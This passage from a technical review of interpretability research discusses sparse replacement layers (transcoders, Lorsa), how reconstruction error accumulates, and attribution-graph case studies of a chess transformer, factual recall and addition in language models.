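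### A chess model with every layer decomposed

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained both kinds of sparse layer for BT4, a model from the Leela Chess Zero project. BT4 has 15 layers and treats the board as 64 tokens, one per square. It plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, by assigning a probability to each possible move. Each sparse layer had 16,384 features, with 30 active per square. (The paper counts Lorsa heads as features.)

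The researchers measured the error of each layer in two ways:

$$\text{norm ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{y}-y\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y\|}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{y}-y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar{y}\|^2}$$

The norm ratio was below 0.3 and explained variance (1 minus FVU) was above 0.6 for every transcoder and every Lorsa layer. Lorsa explained less variance in the middle layers than elsewhere. The researchers suggest that information moves in more complex and less linear ways there. But Zhuo and colleagues found that the MLPs of Qwen3-8B were also hardest to replace in the middle layers, so the cause may not be specific to attention.

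A layer's replacement can have both an error under 30% and an explained variance of little more than 60% if much of the layer's output is the same for every token. Suppose every output is the sum of a constant part of length 12 and a varying part of length 5 at right angles to it, so that the output has length 13. An error of length 3 gives a norm ratio of 3/13, or 0.23, but it leaves 9/25 of the variance unexplained, so explained variance is 0.64. A replacement that learned only the constant would have a norm ratio of 5/13, or 0.38. The constant is easy to learn because a sparse layer can store it in its bias without using any features. Explained variance is therefore the better guide to how much of the layer's computation the replacement captures.

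Both figures compare one sparse layer at a time with the layer it replaces, so they don't measure how well the whole substituted model would choose moves. Shabalin and Piotrowski care more about testing the whole model, because a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own.

To explain particular moves in the chess study, Lin and colleagues test what a feature does by subtracting its contribution from the original model's residual stream and letting the original layers compute the rest. These explanations don't depend on running the substituted model, so errors can't build up from layer to layer. However, the resulting paths can omit whatever the sparse layers missed.

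In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives the move a probability of only 28.8%, behind another capture at 35.8%. A transcoder feature in the first layer detects the player's own pawns. When Lin and colleagues removed its contribution on the square g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. Taking the g2 pawn off the board instead raised it to 91.7%, so for this single-square lookup, one feature accounts for almost all of the pawn's effect.

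The results were less complete for information that attention moves across the board. The checkmate works only because a bishop on d3 also controls h7, and three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that route in all three features lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show how much the move normally depends on these features. The researchers think the effect is spread across features with similar functions in several layers. Some of the missing effect could also come from features they didn't alter or from Lorsa's error.

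Simple features were also easier to describe accurately. A feature for the opponent's knights was active on every such knight in the sample and on nothing else. A feature for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen matched the researchers' rule in 67% of its activations, and it was active on only 10% of the squares where the rule applied. The rule may be too broad, because the model may divide such threats into finer types, each with its own feature. This result is weaker evidence about the replacement layers than the experiment with the pawn.

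### From the chessboard to language

The BT4 result shows that 30 sparse layers can be trained for a capable chess model without any failing badly. But chess is a favourable case. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are only 832 combinations of square and content, far fewer than the features in each layer. A language model's vocabulary, by contrast, can have several times as many tokens as a Lorsa layer has heads. The chess result therefore provides little evidence about rare names, copying unfamiliar text, or attention across thousands of tokens, and none about factual recall.

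The Lorsa layers also started with the original QK weights, which help determine where each layer attends, and kept the structure of Smolgen, a part of BT4 that helps attention represent the positions of squares. Learning attention patterns from random weights would probably have made their errors larger, although random initial weights made almost no difference in the language-model tests described earlier.

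Another difference is which errors affect the output. BT4 scores a move from its vectors for two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. An error on any of the other 62 squares after the last layer can't change that score, yet the averages weight all 64 squares equally. A language model predicts each next token from a single position, but that position may depend on many earlier ones through attention. Errors at the earlier positions affect the prediction only if attention carries them forward, and the averages combine those errors with the rest.

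### How errors accumulate

A small calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates why a model can drift far from the original even when every sparse layer is fairly accurate. Take a model with 20 layers in which each replaced part adds an error 1% as long as the residual stream. Assume that these errors point in unrelated directions and that the length of the stream stays the same. If $n$ is the number of replaced parts per layer (1 for MLPs alone, 2 for MLPs and attention), and each layer multiplies the existing error by $g$, the error after layer $l$ is

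$$E_l^2 = (g\,E_{l-1})^2 + n \cdot (1\%)^2$$

The factor $g$ describes how later layers respond to a residual stream that already contains a small error. When $g=1$, they pass the error on without enlarging it.

| Illustrative error after 20 layers | Errors only add up ($g=1$) | Existing error grows by 10% per layer ($g=1.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs replaced | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| MLPs and attention replaced | 6.3% | 20.5% |

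In this example, replacing attention as well makes the final error about 1.4 times as long, while growth of 10% per layer more than triples it. The error could be larger in a real model because of effects the calculation leaves out. For example, if all the errors pointed in the same direction, 40 of them would add up to 40% even without any growth.

Growth also changes which layers contribute most to the final error. With $g=1.1$, an error from the first layer is about six times as long by the end, and the first five layers cause 63% of the final squared error. An error from layer 10 would have to start more than twice as long as one from layer 1 to have the same effect at the output. Middle layers can therefore have the highest FVU while early layers contribute more to the wrong prediction. To find out which layers matter most in a real model, one would have to replace them one at a time,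 measure how the prediction changes, and compare that with replacing them together.

Attribution graphs avoid this growth in error because the local replacement model adds each error back as a constant. But a late feature reads the whole residual stream, so its input still includes a contribution from every earlier error node on its token, and replacing attention as well as the MLPs doubles the number of those nodes. These contributions can be large even when FVU is modest. At an FVU of 20%, an error at right angles to the reconstruction is half as long as the reconstruction. A later feature that reads from a random direction would then receive, on average, half as much from the error as from all the features in that layer combined.

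Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted graphs in which each edge passes through only one attention layer, so that they could tell which heads carried it. They tried multi-token transcoders for attention, and also SAEs on attention outputs alongside ordinary transcoders or CLTs. With both methods, error accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes supplied most of the attributions. Neither method used Lorsa, so the finding doesn't prove that complete replacement models fail in the same way. But Lorsa also leaves an error in every attention layer, which is what caused the buildup in these methods.

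### The cost of starting afresh at every layer

Kamath and colleagues chose a third method, an SAE on the residual stream at each layer. Each SAE reconstructs the sum of everything the model has added up to that point, so its error comes from one reconstruction, however many layers came before. A late feature in a transcoder graph, by contrast, receives the errors of all earlier layers. In the calculation above, the residual-stream method would replace the running sum of errors with a separate error at each layer.

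In an SAE-based graph, one feature may influence another through an original MLP, with all its nonlinear neurons. Kamath and colleagues approximate this influence with a gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change on that particular prompt. They warn that the resulting attributions may be uninterpretable or hold only for that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders to solve this problem with SAEs. An SAE-based graph also has no replacement model behind it. Kamath and colleagues use the SAE's encoder only to find which features are active, while a transcoder's encoder is part of the substitute computation.

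Connecting only neighbouring layers also makes paths longer, because a fact that enters the residual stream early and stays there unchanged needs a new feature at every layer. As in per-layer transcoder graphs, paths lose strength to error nodes at each step. If features supply 95% of the input at each of 15 steps, a path through all of them keeps only $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$ of its strength.

Each error may also do more damage, as it did in Lieberum and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2. This is a smaller problem in graphs, which keep the true activations, than in a model that runs on the reconstructions. The approach has also worked outside language. Kim, Kim and colleagues describe a vision transformer's computations through features in its residual stream, and report circuits that are faithful and much simpler than the original.

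The attributions come without a margin of error, whichever layers are replaced. Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed connection between two transcoder features reflects the original model only to the extent that each transcoder matches its MLP, and that the attributions include no bound on the mismatch. An edge in an attribution graph may therefore look equally precise whether the layers it depends on have an FVU of 5% or 40%.

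### Complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B

OpenMOSS has built complete replacement models for a language model. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that the website Neuronpedia could draw the replacement models' attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers. The graphs contain transcoder features and Lorsa heads. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* supplies the missing explanation of where the model attends by listing the features that contributed most to each Lorsa head's attention, both singly and in pairs, with one feature at the current token and the other at the token it attends to.

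Neither description of the release includes reconstruction errors by layer or graph scores with and without Lorsa. The release adds a working tool, but it doesn't show whether error accumulates as it did in Anthropic's work or which tasks are most affected.

Comparing the scores would take some care, because adding Lorsa to a graph can lower its replacement score even when the new graph explains more. For example, in a graph with only MLPs replaced, the output might draw 80% of its input from a "Rome" feature on an earlier token, through frozen attention, and 20% from error nodes. If Lorsa heads then account for 85% of what attention carries, they supply 68% of that input, and attention error nodes supply 12%. The share without errors falls from 0.80 to 0.68, even though the new graph identifies the heads and can explain why they attended to "Rome". The old score was higher because frozen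 attention is treated as fully explained.

The graphs are also large. Neuronpedia lists about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active per token. Over 28 layers that makes 1,792 active heads per token, not counting transcoder features. The CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model had 88 active features per token in total. Most of the heads probably have little influence on any one prediction, and the software can drop those from the drawing, but only after someone has traced all of them. Zhuo and colleagues considered 100 prompts a substantial evaluation even for CLTs with 289 to 452 active features per token.

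*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B, which gives some idea of where the model is sensitive to error. SAEs on MLP outputs tended to preserve the model's performance better than those on attention outputs, so errors in attention may affect the model's behavior more. For some of the SAEs, performance dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4 and then gradually recovered from layer 5 to the last layer, even though SAEs at every depth explained a substantial share of the variance.

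The weak spot is therefore earlier than in the chess model, where it was in the middle layers, but the chess study measured explained variance and the Qwen study also measured performance. Errors that grow from layer to layer could explain part of the difference, because an error in layer 3 passes through many more layers than one in layer 20. They can't explain why the drop came only after the first two layers. The paper suggests instead that layers at different depths play different roles.

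### What the error contains

An error node could contain features that a larger dictionary would find, computations that no sparse layer of this form can express, or distortions that the sparse layer introduced. In complete replacement models, more training would help only with the first.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this question for SAEs in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, before CLTs or Lorsa existed. They found that a linear function of an SAE's input vector could predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of its length. We can therefore predict quite accurately how large an SAE's error on a token will be, but only partly what the SAE will miss.

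A linear function of an SAE's input can predict its error even when no features are missing. If an SAE always returned its input scaled to 90% of its length, the error would be 10% of the input, and a linear function would predict it perfectly. Linearly predictable error would be more informative for a transcoder, because its input and target are different vectors. It would mean that part of the MLP acts as a fixed linear map that the sparse features failed to copy.

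Skip connections can supply such a linear map, with mixed results. In transcoders, they reduced the damage to predictions, which suggests that some of the linear error affects the output. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron replacements, they improved only the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so linear error can also be large without affecting the output much.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the remaining half may be of a different kind. They tried to reduce it by searching for better feature activations on each input while leaving the dictionary unchanged. This helped only very slightly, so a poor choice of active features isn't the main cause. A linear function of the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more, so features found by earlier SAEs could recover some of what a later one missed. CLTs exploit a similar overlap, but the proportions may differ because CLTs have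 a different training target.

For attention, Lorsa's errors overlap with those of SAEs, which suggests that the sparse description itself is one cause of error. Features active on a large share of tokens may be another gap. Lin, Jin and colleagues found such dense features hard to interpret in the chess model, and they list reconstruction error as one of several possible reasons.

Engels and colleagues also found that larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did. If this holds for a complete replacement model, and the same tokens are hard at every layer, its errors will build up on those tokens. In the earlier calculation, an average error of 1% per layer could mean an error of 10% on one token in ten and none on the others. With only the MLPs replaced and no growth, the hard tokens would have a final error of 45%, compared with 4.5% if the error were spread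 evenly across tokens. The scrambled words in the malware request to Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example.

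## Factual recall and token-level lookups

Average error can't show whether a replacement captures a particular task, so researchers also study single prompts. They draw the attribution graph for one prediction, infer a mechanism from it, and then alter the features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. A successful case study is good evidence that the model uses the mechanism on that prompt, but weak evidence about how often the method works.

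In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, which they call a biased sample. They don't break the estimate down by task, so we can't use it to judge whether the method works better on recall than on arithmetic.

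A 25% success rate is enough to find a good example for most tasks. If each prompt independently had that chance of giving a clear graph, four prompts for the same task would give at least one clear graph 68% of the time ($1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$).

Researchers also simplify each graph before they interpret it. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers sort the features into groups by hand and draw arrows between the groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method gave all the groups they needed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) still describe labelling and grouping as "highly manual" in their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for drawing these graphs.

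Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any intervention, so they could not adjust a group until it gave the expected result. They could still have favoured prompts whose graphs looked clear.

### Michael Jordan and basketball

Anthropic's 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths in the graph. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that make the names of all sports more likely. The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and leads to features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

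The two paths produce the right answer by adding their contributions to the logits. Suppose the general path adds 3 to the logits of both "basketball" and "football", and the Jordan path adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football". "Basketball" then gets 5 and "football" gets 2, and no feature has to detect Jordan and "sport" together. The parallelogram constraint therefore causes no difficulty here.

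Interventions supported this explanation. Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features strongly affected the answer but had a smaller effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the Jordan path also had a large effect.

The features that identify Jordan are much less tidy. His name takes two tokens, so attention has to bring information about "Michael" to the token "Jordan" before an MLP can recognise the pair. One feature in layer 1, the first layer with an MLP, already responds to the full name. But the group labelled "Michael Jordan" also contains features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings. One of them is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues included such features if they had a meaning relevant to the prompt, so the group's label is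 partly their simplification.

Some of the recall also bypasses the MLPs after the name. A direct edge connects the Jordan features to the "basketball" logit through only the OV circuits of attention heads. A head's output matrix turns information about Jordan into support for "basketball". The graph includes the size of this effect, but no feature in it explains the conversion, and a better MLP replacement wouldn't add one.

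The separation of fact and wording also appears in Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues gave the model the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which it continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph for this prompt has separate features for basketball and for Spanish text. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal activation, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

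### When the model doesn't know the person

Given an unfamiliar name in the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball". This fits the two-path account, because the general path can supply a sport even if the model has no path for that particular person.

If a user asks the same question in a chat, the model replies that it can't find a record of Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in chats. When the question is about a famous person such as Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress these default features. When the researchers strengthened these suppressing features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

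Recognising a name and retrieving a fact about it are partly separate lookups, so the model can succeed at the first and fail at the second. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it recognised his name but gave a well-known paper that he didn't write. Several of the features for familiar people and known answers were weakly active on this question, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

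Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the circuit, because activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Recall can also take two steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

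The graph has the intermediate step. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested each part by pushing the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital almost unchanged. The model then named other state capitals.
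- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.
- Replacing the Texas features with California features, which the researchers had taken from the same prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

Changes in the answer are the most informative of these results. The researchers hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. The original model's remaining layers then compute the final answer, which could have differed from the graph's prediction.

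Hanna and colleagues reproduced the swap on Gemma 2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their activation on the Oakland prompt. The intervention lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44.1% to 8.7% and made "Sacramento" the top answer at 30.3%.

Interventions this strong show that the state features can control the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on them. Suppose the Texas features add 1 to the logit of "Austin", a direct route from Dallas adds 4, and the next-best token has a logit of 2. Switching off the Texas features leaves "Austin" at 4, so it is still the top answer. Multiplying them by −4 lowers "Austin" to 0, which changes the answer even though the Texas features supplied only a fifth of its original logit.

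The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku also has positive edges from Dallas features straight to Austin features, so a direct route is a real possibility. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. The shortcut may belong to the model, but training also favors cross-layer transcoders that skip intermediate steps, as Lange and colleagues showed with their hand-built model. This bias makes the Texas step more convincing, because training would have favored leaving it out, so it probably isn't an artifact of the transcoder.

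### From one prompt to a general rule

A case study is more useful if the connections it finds also hold on other prompts. Transcoders seem to make it possible to find such connections, because the weight between two features on the same token doesn't change from prompt to prompt. But a large weight may never matter. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

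They attribute this to interference, because two features with overlapping directions can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. The researchers therefore adjusted the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ from source $i$ to target $j$ using the features' activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ on real text:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

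If the two features are never active together, the numerator is zero and the connection disappears. After this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. Many unrelated features dropped off the list, while another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee remained.

The correction also moved some connections with extremely small weights near the top because their features are often active together, so a high rank may mostly reflect which topics appear in the same texts. The adjusted weights cover only influence within a single token, so they leave out the step in which attention carries a fact about Jordan to the end of the sentence.

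### A test on 1,500 phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided hand-picked prompts by testing a simpler kind of lookup on a large scale. They first compared transcoder features with neurons on 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming code and factual recall. On average, neurons did at least as well in every model. The tasks where transcoders did better consistently involved detecting a bigram, a particular pair of words such as "social security".

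The researchers then collected 1,500 common bigrams from web text whose words occur together far more often than by chance. For each bigram, they used 1,600 examples with the whole phrase and 1,600 with only one of its words. A unit therefore has to do more than respond to "security" to pass the test for "social security". For each of the first six layers, they trained a simple classifier on one or more of the layer's units.

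They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random example with the phrase higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They also took the best single unit for each phrase and checked whether the text that activates it most contains the phrase.

| Units tested | AUC with one unit, across layers | Strongest example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
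| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Google DeepMind's transcoders | 0.96–0.99 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoders | 0.98–0.99 | 21.7% |

The paper also reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for Gemma's neurons, which seems inconsistent with a match rate of zero. The AUC probably describes several neurons used together, because the results by layer are 0.98–0.99 with eight neurons. The match rate describes only one neuron.

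Even a single neuron can separate the examples well without representing the phrase. Suppose a neuron activates at 2 on "social security", 0 when either word appears without the other, and 10 on "pension fund". It would get a perfect AUC for "social security" but respond more strongly to "pension fund". This is why Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that classification accuracy alone can show whether a unit represents a concept.

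The match rate is a strict test because a neuron that responds to the phrase still fails if it responds more strongly to something else. The 75.6% rate therefore shows that Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B usually have a feature devoted to the phrase. The zero rate for that model's neurons doesn't show that the original layer fails to represent phrases, since several neurons together could represent one.

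### Does the method find lookups or create them?

The results for Qwen suggest that training strongly affects whether phrase features appear. A plain TopK transcoder had a similar AUC to the Matryoshka version, but its match rate was 2.6%, while the Matryoshka version's was 21.7%. Both transcoders replaced layers of the same model, so the difference can't come from how that model represents phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference mainly to the training method and are unsure how far the original models represent these bigrams as units.

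In Olah's small model, the transcoder learned a single feature for a frequently repeated combination of inputs. A transcoder might create a phrase feature in the same way, since a common phrase is also a frequent combination. One phrase feature can replace separate features for its words, so fewer features are active whether or not the model treats the phrase as a unit.

There is also evidence that models have units for phrases. Gemma 4 26B-A4B replaces one large MLP with many small blocks of neurons, and only a few blocks run on each token. Without a transcoder, the best single neuron from these blocks matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. The blocks have about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. A model with more neurons may be able to represent some phrases with one neuron each, instead of spreading them over several as a smaller model has to.

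Transcoders can sometimes separate the meanings that a single neuron mixes together. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined a layer of Gemma 3 4B as it translated the Russian word for "red". The layer has no neuron just for red, and the model instead uses three neurons that each have other meanings as well. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that respond only to red. For one of the three neurons, the cases in which the transcoder feature was also active formed a group clearly separate from the neuron's other uses. The researchers treat this result, which comes from a single prompt, as preliminary evidence that the transcoder found a real distinction.

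The evidence for the Texas features is stronger than for most phrase features, because changing them changed the original model's answer in a specific and predictable way. The bigram test included no such intervention. Lookups suit the design of sparse layers, but the method also favours them and may divide a model's knowledge into more separate entries than the model itself uses. A clean phrase feature alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model uses a separate entry for that phrase or the method introduced it.

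### Moving the fact to the answer

In the graph for Gemma 2 2B, the Texas features are on the token "Dallas", but the model predicts the capital at the last token, so attention has to move the information between them. Lindsey and colleagues often saw a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where earlier tokens had important features only in the earlier layers, while the last token had them at every depth.

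The graph shows that information about Texas reached the last token, but not why attention selected "Dallas" as its source. In some recall tasks, this selection helps determine the answer. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", features for antonyms seem to promote "large" by changing where attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their method, because the graph can't represent this effect on attention.

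## Arithmetic

Addition is a stricter test than factual recall because the effect of one number on the answer depends on the other. A fact such as Michael Jordan's sport can come from separate contributions that add up in the logits. Since a single feature can't detect a general sum (the parallelogram constraint), a sparse layer should need a table of digit pairs followed by a second step. Researchers have found such a table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers have also compared transcoder features in Llama 3.1 8B with the neurons that do the adding.

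### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with "95". (The prefix helps the 18-layer research model, which shows the same structure less clearly.)

To see what each feature on the "=" token does, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew an operand plot, a square grid with the first number along one side, the second along the other, and the feature's activation in each cell. Unlike a handful of text examples, the plot completely describes when the feature is active on these sums. Its pattern suggests a label:

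- "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, whatever the other is. For example, one is active when a number ends in 9, and another when a number is close to 59. Their plots show horizontal or vertical stripes.
- Lookup-table features respond to a combination of the two numbers. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so its plot is a grid of evenly spaced points. Others respond to pairs of approximate sizes.
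- Sum features respond to the total. Their plots show diagonal stripes, because $a+b$ is constant along a diagonal.

In the attribution graph, these features form three parallel paths. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the lookup feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the magnitude path, features for "about 30" and "about 59" activate less precise lookup features, which lead to a feature for sums of about 92. The third path has intermediate precision.

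The paths combine in features for sums whose last two digits are 95. Neither main path could give the answer alone, but the magnitude path only has to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because only one of them ends in 5. In this account, no feature has to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the rough estimate of the total already includes it.

### Interfering with each path

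Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activation in the original model. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path, including the features for sums ending in 95, but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the magnitude path but not the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate in the model as well as in the graph.

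The graph predicted the new answers less well. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which would be expected if it kept the rough size and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 = 12 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

Part of the difficulty is that a negative activation for "ends in 6" puts the model in a state that no real sum produces, which is different from removing the digit. The graph does not determine which digit should replace the 6. It does predict that the last digit will be wrong and the tens digit will stay correct, and both happened in each case.

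Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 made the model less precise, spreading its answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range. Ameisen and colleagues think the wider range may come from the features for sums near 92.

### From one sum to 10,000

Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. They avoided most of the interference by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these sums.

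Most connections among the remaining features made sense given their operand plots. "Add" features feed lookup features, which feed sum features, as in the graph for 36 + 59. Many features also affect the output directly. For example, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 raises the logits of numbers that end in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

This makes it unlikely that the researchers happened to pick a sum with an unusually tidy graph. However, "most" is their judgement rather than a count, and the fixed weights again omit the step in which attention brings the two numbers to the "=" sign. The interventions also change the original model rather than the replacement model, so they don't show whether a model running on its sparse layers alone could still add.

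### A bag of heuristics

Other researchers have studied how models add without using replacement layers, which gives an outside check on these features. Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and concluded that models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin's group proposed a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise a simple pattern in the numbers or the result and promote the answers that fit it. Some of these patterns are ranges and others are remainders.

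The CLT features mostly match this description. The "add" and sum features correspond to the two kinds of neuron in the earlier work, one for the numbers being added and one for the result. The CLT also has lookup features, which Ameisen and colleagues attribute to the architecture that the model and the CLT share. But Claude's design is not public, and if its MLPs are gated, some of the lookup features could come from the CLT alone.

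### Numbers as dials

The main rival description starts with how a model stores numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the vector for a number $a$ is close to a fixed matrix times this list:

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

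The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. The pair with $T=10$ gives the last digit, and the pair with $T=2$ gives whether the number is odd or even. The researchers call the shape a helix because the numbers advance along a line as they go around the circle.

A model can add two numbers by adding their angles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. For example, to compute 36 + 59 on the dial with $T=10$, where each step is 36 degrees, the model uses the last digits, 6 and 9, which are at 216 and 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the dial with $T=100$, 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees is the position of 95.

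In principle, the slowest dial alone is enough to give the answer, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, while they are on opposite sides of the odd-even dial. Once the last digit is known, the slowest dial can be wrong by almost 18 degrees in either direction without changing the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines a precise last digit with a rough magnitude. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

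Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then turn them into the helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. Restoring 20 of the 448 heads achieved about 84% of the effect of restoring all of them. The evidence for the other two models is less detailed and rests mainly on finding the helix for the sum at the last token.

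An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), found similar periods, of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, in the outputs of both attention and MLP layers. Only the MLP outputs also had strong components with long periods, which vary slowly enough to represent a number's rough size.

### Periodic patterns are not proof of a clock

A periodic pattern alone is weak evidence of how a model adds. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and in older word embeddings that can't do arithmetic. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text.

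They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100. With embeddings from a transformer of about 300 million parameters, the classifier scored 96 at telling odd numbers from even ones and 85 at identifying the last digit. With embeddings from an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text, it did no better than guessing, even though the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups overlapped.

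The case for the helix is stronger because Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on it. They gave GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number, then inserted either the full vector for the right number or an approximation of it, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. One approximation was a nine-component helix, and another was PCA, using the nine directions in which the vectors vary most.

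| Task | Complete vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect and does better than PCA. This shows that GPT-J uses the information on the dials, but the MLPs may not be rotating anything, because a lookup table could produce the same positions. For the dial with $T=10$, each feature in the table would write the right position for one pair of last digits.

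A true rotation needs products of the two numbers' components, as in

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a transcoder feature can't multiply. If the original model rotates, a transcoder has to approximate the rotation with thresholds. The two methods agree on whole numbers but would differ if one moved a number's vector halfway between 6 and 7 on the dial. A rotation would move the answer halfway to the next digit, while a lookup table would tend to jump or fail.

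### Features that fit neither account

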